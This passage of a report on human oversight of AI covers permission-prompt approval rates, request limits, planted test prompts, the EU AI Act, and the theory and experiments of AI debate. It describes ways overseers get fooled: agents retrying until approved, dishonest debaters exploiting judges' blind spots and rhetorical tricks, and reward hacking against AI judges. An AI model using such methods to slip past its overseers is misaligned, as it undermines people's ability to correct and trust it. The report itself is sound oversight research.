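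The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided every time. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the other group.

Part of that last difference is a selection effect, because the people most opposed to an action could rule it out with "never" and so were not asked. But this can't explain why people with rules blocked fewer actions overall. Perhaps having set the rules made them feel protected. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Some of the unrequested actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone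 approved.

The 60% in Yan's study is encouraging for people who want to keep case-by-case approval. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the users knew what they had asked for. The figure is much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, though more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unwanted and the session took about 11 minutes.

A third option, which some agents already allow, is to approve a plan instead of each step. Users seem to read plans, and can catch a misunderstanding there before it spreads. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace the faults in 95 failed agent runs, and half of the faults occurred within the first 18% of the run. But many arose while the agents were carrying out the work, too late for approving a plan at the start to help.

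An agent may also depart from its plan. In the invoice example, the user could have approved a good plan before the agent read the malicious document. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Plan approval is therefore safer if software also checks that each action fits the plan.

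### Limits and rotation

Software can also limit how often an agent may ask. Claude Code's auto mode stops and turns to the user after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This keeps interruptions infrequent and alerts the user that something unusual is happening.

Limiting repeated requests also helps against an agent that keeps trying. If an overseer catches 90% of dangerous requests, an agent that makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one approved. Shutting the agent out after three refusals cuts that chance to 27%. The limit helps little if the overseer catches only 13.6% of dangerous requests, because they would usually approve the first one.

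Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's changes, and Mitchell and colleagues also call for rotation, but neither group tested it for agent oversight. The case for it comes from older work on watchkeeping, where breaks restored performance, and from airports, where European rules limit a screener's time at the X-ray display. Rotation would suit a company with a pool of security staff. It is harder when the overseer is the user, because a replacement wouldn't know what the user meant, and that knowledge is the main thing a person can add to the classifier.

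Yu and colleagues also propose auditing reviewers who approve many changes in a row. This may work for code, where reviewers in their study approved only about a third of changes. It would work badly for permission prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 50 commands in a row 95% of the time.

### Planted test cases

Airports faced the problem of rare threats long before AI agents existed. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake guns and other threats into screeners' X-ray images and records whether the screeners react.

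Many airports now use the system, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains why. The fictional threats make targets more common, which counters the tendency to miss rare ones. They also give screeners regular feedback, which real threats almost never do, and let airports measure each screener's hit rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it. Screeners also said it made the job more engaging.

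The same method would be easy to apply to permission prompts. Anthropic's experiment showed how to do it safely, by changing the text of the prompt but not the real command. A company could plant dangerous prompts in its engineers' daily work and tell them at once when they missed one. This would also answer the main objection to the experiment, because it would measure people on their own projects.

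If an engineer sees 100 prompts a day and two are planted, the company has 40 test cases after 20 working days. A measured hit rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves nearly everything.

The benefit of planted prompts may not extend to kinds of danger that weren't planted. In the probe-trial experiments, planted targets seemed to help by making people expect those specific targets. An engineer who often sees fake deletion commands may get better at noticing deletions but not data leaks. The company would therefore have to vary the planted cases and make them resemble what its agent might do. Planted prompts also can't teach people to recognise a harmful action if the prompt doesn't show the action's effects.

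### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

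- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation matters because second checkers who know someone has already checked tend to miss the same errors. *EU AI Act human oversight* adds that Article 26 makes the organisations that use these systems responsible for their overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

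Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but sets no minimum for the share of problems they must catch and no limit on how much they can be asked to review. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general, which barely address whether people can realistically meet such demands at every decision. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not remove it.

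None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

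## Splitting hard questions into small ones: the theory of decomposition and debate

The user of a coding agent can usually judge a single command, given enough information and time, but some AI work is too large to judge as a whole. A proof can have thousands of steps, and a research project can depend on hundreds of choices that nobody could review in a day. Decomposition and debate are meant to arrange such work so that a person only has to answer small questions. Most of the research on them is mathematical, and many of the theorems assume that the person answers every question correctly.

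### A tree of people

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a thought experiment called HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". A person has a limited time to answer a hard question. They can pass smaller questions to copies of themselves, who have the same time limit and can also consult copies. If everyone asks ten questions, the fifth level down has 100,000 people, none of whom needs to understand the whole problem.

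Since one person can't be copied 100,000 times, Christiano proposed training a model to stand in for the copies. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, a step Christiano called amplification. A new model then learns to produce the same answers alone, and the person uses copies of it to answer harder questions.

Christiano worried about reliability because a large tree of subquestions has many places where a mistake can occur. If the conclusion depends on 1,000 answers and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, all of them will be right only about 0.004% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Asking several copies the same question and combining their answers helps with random errors. It does not help with questions that would reliably mislead a person, which Christiano treated as a separate problem.

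The non-profit research group Ought studied how well people could work this way, under the name factored cognition. For an experiment published in January 2020, its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was sound. This exposed some of the false claims, because the arguments for them contained implausible steps. But participants disagreed so often about individual steps that Ought considered the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps. Smaller questions take less time, but they come with less context, which can make them harder to judge consistently.

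### Letting the debaters find the question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems split the question by arguing for opposite answers. Each side gains by attacking the weakest part of the other's argument, so the debate should narrow to a point that a judge can settle.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the idea with the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a strong program's move is good. But if a second copy of the program plays the best reply, the first copy answers it, and they continue to the end, the novice only has to see who has the higher score. The novice follows just one path through an enormous tree of possible games.

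Amplification needs a person who can think of useful smaller questions, while debate only needs such questions to exist, since the debaters have to find them. A debate fails if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end. Irving and colleagues suggested checking for this by asking the judge's opinion after different statements.

The main theoretical result in "AI safety via debate" concerns ideal debaters with unlimited computing power. A judge who can do only a modest amount of computation could use their debate to solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so takes impractically long.

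### Checking one step in a million

Cross-examination reduces the judge's work further. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) describes an early version in which a debater could question a saved copy of the opponent. This stopped the opponent from changing the meaning of an earlier claim once it became inconvenient.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, used a mathematical version to work out how little of a debate a judge needs to read. They treated the disputed question as a computation made of simple steps, each of which combines two earlier values. The debate then has three stages:

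1. Alice, who defends an answer, writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob, her opponent, either accepts the computation or points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge looks up the result of that step and its two inputs, and checks whether they match.

If Alice is honest, every step follows from the ones before it and Bob has no mistake to point out. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps would have led to the correct answer. A capable Bob finds that step, and the judge sees the mistake.

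The judge reads Bob's pointer and three values. A pointer that can pick out any one of *s* steps takes log₂(*s*) bits, and each value takes one bit, so the total is at most

log₂(*s*) + 3

For a million steps, log₂(1,000,000) is about 20, which makes 23 bits in all. Each doubling of the computation adds only one bit.

| Steps in the computation | Bits in Bob's pointer | Total bits the judge reads |
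|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10 | 13 |
| 1 million | 20 | 23 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 33 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 43 |

The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit can send the judge to one of two places next, so a judge who reads *k* bits can choose among at most about 2ᵏ places. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge needs to read about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the number of bits the judge must read the debate query complexity. They proved that it grows only with the logarithm of the input size for every problem that an efficient debate can solve.

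They also state that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is too low as a general figure. If the number of steps needed to check the original debate were the cube of the input size, the formula would give 63 bits, which is still tiny compared with the length of the debate.

### What a bit leaves out

The number of bits a judge reads doesn't measure how much attention the judge needs. Of the 23 bits, 20 are an address that software could look up, so the judge's real work is to assess one step. This takes a moment if the step is a logical operation on two bits, but it may take a day and a specialist's knowledge if the step is "this experiment rules out the other explanation". The bit count in the theorem would be the same for both.

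The theorem also assumes that everyone knows in advance what the steps are and how they fit together. This is true of a computer program or a formal proof, but not of most research, where people may disagree about whether one claim follows from another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a debate needs when some steps call for human value judgments, and whether debates between real language models would follow the formula.

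Debate may also help only when the judge has a minimum level of ability, an idea that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits to Irving and Askell (2019). If the judge is no better than chance at checking the disputed step, the honest debater has no advantage, however short the debate is.

### When the judge is wrong

Cross-examination handles random errors better than a tree of people does, because the verdict depends on one judgment. If the judge has a 10% chance of a random mistake on the disputed step, the wrong side has about a 10% chance of winning the debate. With five judges who make independent mistakes at that rate, the majority would be wrong about 0.9% of the time.

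Systematic errors are more dangerous because the debaters choose what the judge sees. Suppose Alice is honest and Bob is not. Bob wins if he can find one correct step that the judge will wrongly reject. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of being such a step, a computation of a million steps has about a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰). If Alice is dishonest instead, she can place her false step where the judge will accept it, and Bob may then lose even if he points to that exact step.

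Both attacks require the dishonest debater to have learned where the judge makes mistakes. Training can teach this without any plan to deceive, because debaters that happen to exploit those mistakes win more often. The best reply is that an honest opponent can explain the mistake to a judge, who may then see it even if they would have missed it alone. This should help when the judge has overlooked something, but it may not help when the judge holds a mistaken belief that makes the honest explanation sound wrong.

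AISI treats human error as part of the theory of debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer could use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. AISI's summary lists "good human input" among the argument's requirements. The sketch covers only settings that can tolerate some errors, so it would not justify relying on debate where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

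### An allowance for human error

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving of AISI proposed changing the rules of debate to tolerate a limited number of systematic errors. He started from a standard model in which a debate is a procedure, *M*, that can put questions to a person, *H*. Computer scientists call *H* an oracle, meaning that *M* can use the person's answers but cannot see how the person reached them. Because people are inconsistent, the model assigns a probability to each answer *H* might give, so *H* may answer the same question differently each time. *M* can reduce random error by repeating a question, but to cope with systematic error it has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

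Irving assumed that people are systematically wrong on at most a share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to prove a claim, and Bob tries to refute it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule *R* that marks certain questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. The rule may mark no more than the allowed share:

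Pr(*R* marks a question) ≤ ε

Bob could use this allowance honestly, to correct people's wrong answers, or dishonestly, to overturn their right ones. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives every possible set of errors within the limit.

Suppose ε is 1%. If Alice's argument depends on a narrow subject that makes up 0.5% of all questions, Bob can mark the whole subject and defeat her, even if her claim is true. If she has separate support from several large subjects, Bob can't mark them all. The rule therefore gains safety by rejecting some true claims, so a claim that Alice fails to prove may still be correct.

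A list of every marked question would be far too long for Bob to write. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up, to decide whether to mark it. The judge's side can test Cliff on a random sample to check that he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would need to have worked out his strategy in advance, which could be very hard, and Irving did not have a solution to this.

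The computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone would set ε. Measuring how often people are wrong requires correct answers, which don't exist for many of the questions in a debate. Irving suggested two methods. Researchers could compare ordinary judges with teams that have more expertise and time, which would give at least some information about the error rate. Or developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly.

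Comparing ordinary judges with better-resourced teams would miss any errors that both make. A developer who raises ε until progress stops finds the largest error allowance that still permits progress, which may be smaller than the real error rate. If people are wrong on 3% of the questions but progress stops above 1%, the guarantee no longer holds, and nothing in the debate would reveal this. Irving acknowledged that setting ε this way wasn't ideal, but expected that developers would have to set many safety limits like this.

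The same discussion raised a problem with measuring errors as a share of all questions. The questions relevant to a hard problem are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to mark all of them. Measuring errors as a share of the questions that trained debaters actually ask would make this harder, because a larger share of those questions would be relevant. People's error rate is also likely to be highest on those questions.

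### False arguments that nobody can locate the flaw in

So far, an honest Bob has always been able to find Alice's false step. But real AI systems have limited computing power, and it can be much easier to construct a flawed argument than to find the flaw. Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

For example, fast tests can show that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice might claim that such a number is prime and divide the claim into 1,000 smaller ones, each stating that no factor lies in a certain range. Bob knows that the overall claim is false, but he may not be able to find a range that contains a factor. If he guesses, he'll probably pick a true claim and lose. He could show the judge the fast test in this case, but many practical questions have no such shortcut.

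An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, solved the problem for debaters with limited computing power, but only for a narrower class of questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) extended the class by no longer requiring Bob to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

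Suppose Alice's argument depends on 100 smaller claims all being true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 99% probability of being true. If the claims are treated as independent, these estimates imply only a 37% chance that the whole argument is sound (0.99¹⁰⁰). Alice can't show that any single estimate is far off, so her argument fails.

A dishonest Bob could use the same estimates against an argument whose 100 claims are all true, and an honest Alice would struggle to show that 99% should have been 100%. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, meaning those in which small doubts about the parts do not change the conclusion. One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and go by the majority.

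Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledged that a judge can't verify this independence by asking people more questions. The post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* argues that a prover could supply evidence that passes every check a judge could run but is correlated enough to remove the majority's safety margin. Its author doesn't work on debate and had not had the argument checked by anyone who does, so the details may be wrong. The general worry is reasonable, though, and Bowkis and colleagues raise it about safety research.

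### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of stable arguments with simpler rules. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one of her smaller claims at random and continue the debate on that claim.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support the assumption, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim by checking one at random. If Alice had said that only 50 papers supported the assumption, one error would be enough to overturn her majority, and Bob would have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it. Under the new rules, he can object to the 50-paper argument without checking any papers.

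Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number, ρ, which is about 4 for the argument with 66 papers and 50 for the argument with 50. If the debate goes down *d* levels, a false claim by Alice leads to her defeat with a probability of at least

1/ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024. About 3,100 debates would give a 95% chance of catching her at least once, and each debate ends with at most one human judgment. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take 99⁵ judgments, or about 9.5 billion.

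This protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the earlier one held on average over many questions. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while in prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on how Alice chooses to lie. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as an oracle can do substantially better on these problems.

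If judges make random mistakes on 1% of the final questions, an honest Alice would lose about 31 of the 3,100 debates by accident. A lie might add only three more losses, which would be very hard to distinguish from the accidental ones. Using five independent judges on each final question would reduce the accidental losses to about 0.03 on average, but would require roughly 15,500 judgments.

More judgments would not correct a shared mistake, because the theory has no independent standard of truth. In Li and colleagues' model, the right answer to a final question is whatever the human oracle says. The theorems therefore guarantee that a debate reaches the conclusion that people's answers imply. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of evidence, even a perfectly honest debate will carry that mistake into its conclusion.

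### Judge hacking and juries

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines how a dishonest debater could exploit such mistakes. Judge hacking means winning through a judge's errors instead of by having the better case. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the judge-hacking paper's main conclusion, which is that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

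In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei considered a more extreme form of manipulation, in which an AI system persuades the judge to do something dangerous. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to achieve this, so they recommended short statements so that the opponent could point out an attempt before it succeeded. Short statements are less useful against ordinary biases, which a word or two of jargon can trigger. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested four rhetorical tricks in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* and found that the tricks shifted people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them.

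A jury, like any panel of reviewers, helps only to the extent that its members have different blind spots. Suppose each of five judges is systematically wrong on 1% of questions. If their blind spots are independent, a majority will be wrong on only about one question in 100,000. If they all share the same blind spots, the jury will still be wrong on 1%.

Juries of AI judges can be far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that expanding a jury of identical small models from one member to five raised its accuracy on one test only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent either. People probably differ more than copies of one model, but judges recruited and trained by the same company could still share many assumptions.

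A skilled debater can exploit even a good jury's rare mistakes. If the majority misjudges one step in 100,000, a debate about a million steps would still contain about ten misjudged steps, and the debater needs only one. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore argue that a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer it towards. A test on typical claims would not measure whether it can.

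Combining a jury with Irving's allowance for errors might help, since a jury with a lower error rate would let developers choose a smaller ε and reject fewer true claims. They would still have to estimate how often the jury is wrong. Debate can also make a judge harder to exploit without making the judge more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that models trained on an AI judge's verdicts learned to get high scores without solving the task, and that training them against an opponent reduced this. The researchers could measure the effect because the tasks were mathematics problems with known answers.

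## Human judges in debate experiments

The theory of debate mostly takes the judge's answers as given. Experiments with human judges measure how often those answers are right. In a typical experiment, people see a question with two possible answers, read or join a debate between them, and choose one. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore be right 50% of the time.

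### Stories the judge could not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories of about 6,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, both debated and judged. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

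Debate gave no such advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was less persuasive than human consultants when defending a wrong answer, misleading judges in 13% of those consultancies, compared with 40% for humans.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and a stronger AI debater. Its 21 human judges scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. In a separate test with AI judges, verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This supports the main hope behind debate, that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one.

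Debate did so well partly because the story was hidden from the judge. Suppose one debater says that the captain died, and the other quotes a later passage in which he wakes up. The quotation gives the judge the missing fact, so there is no difficult reasoning to follow. A dishonest consultant has no reason to reveal that passage. In Michael's consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant in 52% of the mistaken verdicts.

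In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that debate's advantage shrank in earlier experiments when judges could read the passage. They think some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from checking answers better. People who oversee AI, however, can often see the whole program or proof but can't tell whether it is right. The paper also argues that consultancy can look artificially weak if the consultant has to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

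### Contested claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. They selected 68 judges from 650 people who answered a survey about it. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds of argument by GPT-4o, which could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

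| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Debate, all | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Consultancy, all | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were right about 15 percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was under 5 points and could easily be due to chance.

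The published figures also show how strongly people followed the consultant. They chose the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for it, and about 37% when the consultant argued against it. If people responded the same way to a consultant who was right 70% of the time, they would score about 70%, the same as with debate. Assuming that an adviser is wrong half the time makes sense for an AI system that may be deceptive, but it is harsh for an ordinary one.

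The two groups of judges also differed. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges started out only slightly more accurate, but careful judges with some practice may learn more from any discussion.

### Unfamiliar facts

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting different people for each condition and giving each person one session. Their questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For one question, participants had to decide whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debaters had no secret text to quote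 from, although participants were not allowed to look anything up.

In the main debate condition, 38 of the 92 people (41.3%) chose the right answer before the debate and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. Nineteen switched to the right answer, and four switched away from it. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, the largest increase in any single-judge condition.

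The low starting point makes the debate result look somewhat better than it is. More people began with the wrong answer than the right one, so if the 23 switches had nothing to do with the truth, 13 or 14 of them would still have been to the right answer. The actual number was 19, which suggests the debates conveyed some information about which answer was right. But the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing.

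Two other groups in Carro's study gave a verdict after reading a debate and before discussing it with anyone. Across these groups and the main group (324 people), accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is probably the best estimate of the effect in the study.

Debate corrected mistaken beliefs only partly. In the main condition, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44% among people who started with a false belief about the general topic, and from 62% to 70% among those who started with a true one.

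### Juries and weighted votes

Carro and colleagues also estimated how accurate judges would be in groups. After the experiment, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

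The advantage of weighting is tiny in absolute terms, since 65.3% is 47 groups and 62.5% is 45. The gain from voting itself is easier to explain. If each judge has a 59% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of three will be right with probability

0.59³ + 3 × 0.59² × 0.41 ≈ 63%

This is very close to the observed 62.5%, so these people's mistakes seem to have been fairly independent.

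Independent mistakes are less common among AI judges. *SLMJury* (2026) tested juries of small language models that judged whether answers were correct. The best jury of three scored 89.61%, only slightly more than the best single judge's 89.55%, because the strongest models mostly made the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues likewise found no reliable gain from expanding panels of AI judges from three to seven.

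Discussion did not make people more accurate either. Groups of two to four people read the debate and then discussed the question in a chat room for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When three copies of one AI model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Members in the minority often gave in to the majority, whether it was right or wrong. On this evidence, separate votes work at least as well as a discussion, and they are simpler.

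The 65.3% accuracy also depends on the mix of groups. Carro and colleagues gave half of the groups a majority who began with a true belief about the topic, and the other half a majority who began with a false one. After the debate, weighted votes were right in 86% of the groups that started with a correct majority and 44% of those that started with a mistaken one. If three-quarters of the groups had started with a mistaken majority, overall accuracy would have been about 55%. A developer who recruits judges for a question that most people misunderstand should expect accuracy closer to 44% than to 86%.

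### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

The debaters in these experiments had instructions to win, but the researchers didn't tell them which human weaknesses to exploit. Liu and colleagues did. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in four short detective stories. One side argued for the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often blamed. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a rhetorical technique:

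- anchoring, which organises the case around facts stated at the start;
- logical fallacies, such as presenting only two possibilities when there are more;
- jargon that makes the argument sound expert;
- verbosity, which makes the same case at greater length.

Each of the 369 participants read one debate but not the story. Half of the tricks helped the true side and half the false one, so the experiment could separate persuasion from accuracy. People chose the first speaker's side 66.9% of the time when that side used a trick, and 49.7% of the time when its opponent did. The average shift towards the side using a trick was half of that difference, or 8.6 percentage points. The true average could plausibly be from 2.9 to 14.2 points.

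No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but only 72 to 76 people judged each technique. The study therefore shows that such techniques can work as a group, but not which ones do.

Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect. They tested each manipulation on six AI models, kept it only if it moved at least one verdict in the intended direction and none in the other, and rewrote any that failed until it passed. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for manipulations that had already worked on an AI model, and the average for untested ones is probably smaller. The selected manipulations may still be more relevant to oversight, because training would also favor whatever wins and could involve far more variations, tested on the actual judges.

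In the four debates without tricks, people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, slightly more than when the first speaker used a trick. Nearly all of the change from this baseline came from debates in which the second speaker used a trick. The statistical model was based on the assumption that a trick helps either speaker equally, but with only 72 people in the baseline, it is hard to tell whether that is true.

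The researchers also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may well matter, but this comparison can't show that it does, because that side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two. One pair of stories may have been harder.

Together, the published figures imply that people were right about 52% of the time overall, and 51% in the debates without tricks. The format barely helped them find the culprit, even when both sides argued plainly. This is a much worse result for debate than the 8.6 points.

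Participants who were most sure of their verdicts were right less than half the time, and those who said they knew a manipulation technique were as likely as anyone else to be swayed by it. Participants reported noticing biased arguments in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the ordinary ones. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48% of the time compared with 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit.

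Weighting judges' votes by confidence helps only if more confident judges are more often right. In Carro's study, judges who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. But consultancy raised confidence without raising accuracy, and Liu's most confident judges did no better than the rest. If a debater learned to make judges confidently wrong, weighted voting would give those judges more influence.

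Rules about evidence might be a better defence than asking judges to watch for tricks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* instructed its AI judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it, and warned that the debater might cite results that don't exist. A human judge could apply a similar rule without being able to check the result. Liu and colleagues found that participants who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else who gave a reason. But most of the verdicts based on physical evidence came from the two easier stories, so the rule would need its own test.

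### What the experiments supply

These judges worked in better conditions than most people who label data or approve actions for a living. Their texts were short, with at most 600 words in Carro's debates, at most 900 in Khan's, and about 600 to 850 in Liu's, judging by the study's reading timer. Participants in Carro's and Liu's studies judged only one debate each, so they had no time to get bored or tired. They also knew that one of the two answers was always wrong, whereas in most routine work faults are rarer and people start to expect none.

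The researchers also gave judges incentives to be careful. Liu and colleagues offered about $18 an hour and 50 cents extra for a correct verdict. Carro and colleagues paid averages of £10 to £20 an hour, depending on the condition. Judges in Michael's study learned the right answer after every debate and could see their ranking on a leaderboard. Developers can copy the pay and the leaderboard, but they can give immediate feedback only on questions whose answers somebody already knows.

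Software made it hard to skip the reading. In Liu's study, each turn had a timer based on 600 words a minute, and participants had to mark the turn as read before the next one opened. Even so, 29 of 400 participants read faster than 400 words a minute, and the researchers excluded them and two others who failed a question about the story. Rahman and colleagues required a written comment after each round and discarded unusually quick sessions.

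Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They dropped people who failed an attention check, finished too quickly or, in some cases, belonged to a group with too many members. In routine work, careless judgments would count unless the employer looked for them.

Michael and colleagues found that their judges, though motivated and partly expert, still had lapses of attention. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after a single round, before either side could answer the other. A developer could fix the second problem by requiring another round, though judges would then have more to read.

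A session in Rahman's study took about 11 minutes. At that rate, if three people judged a debate about each of the 33,000 requests that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model, they would need about 18,000 hours in total, or roughly nine years of full-time work for one person. An employer under pressure to reduce those hours would probably start by cutting the features that made people read carefully.

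### People and AI systems as judges

The experiments disagree about whether people or AI systems are better judges of a debate.

| Experiment | People after debate | AI judges after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 88% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 70% | 70%, or 78% with a human profile |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar facts | 58% | 79% to 96% |

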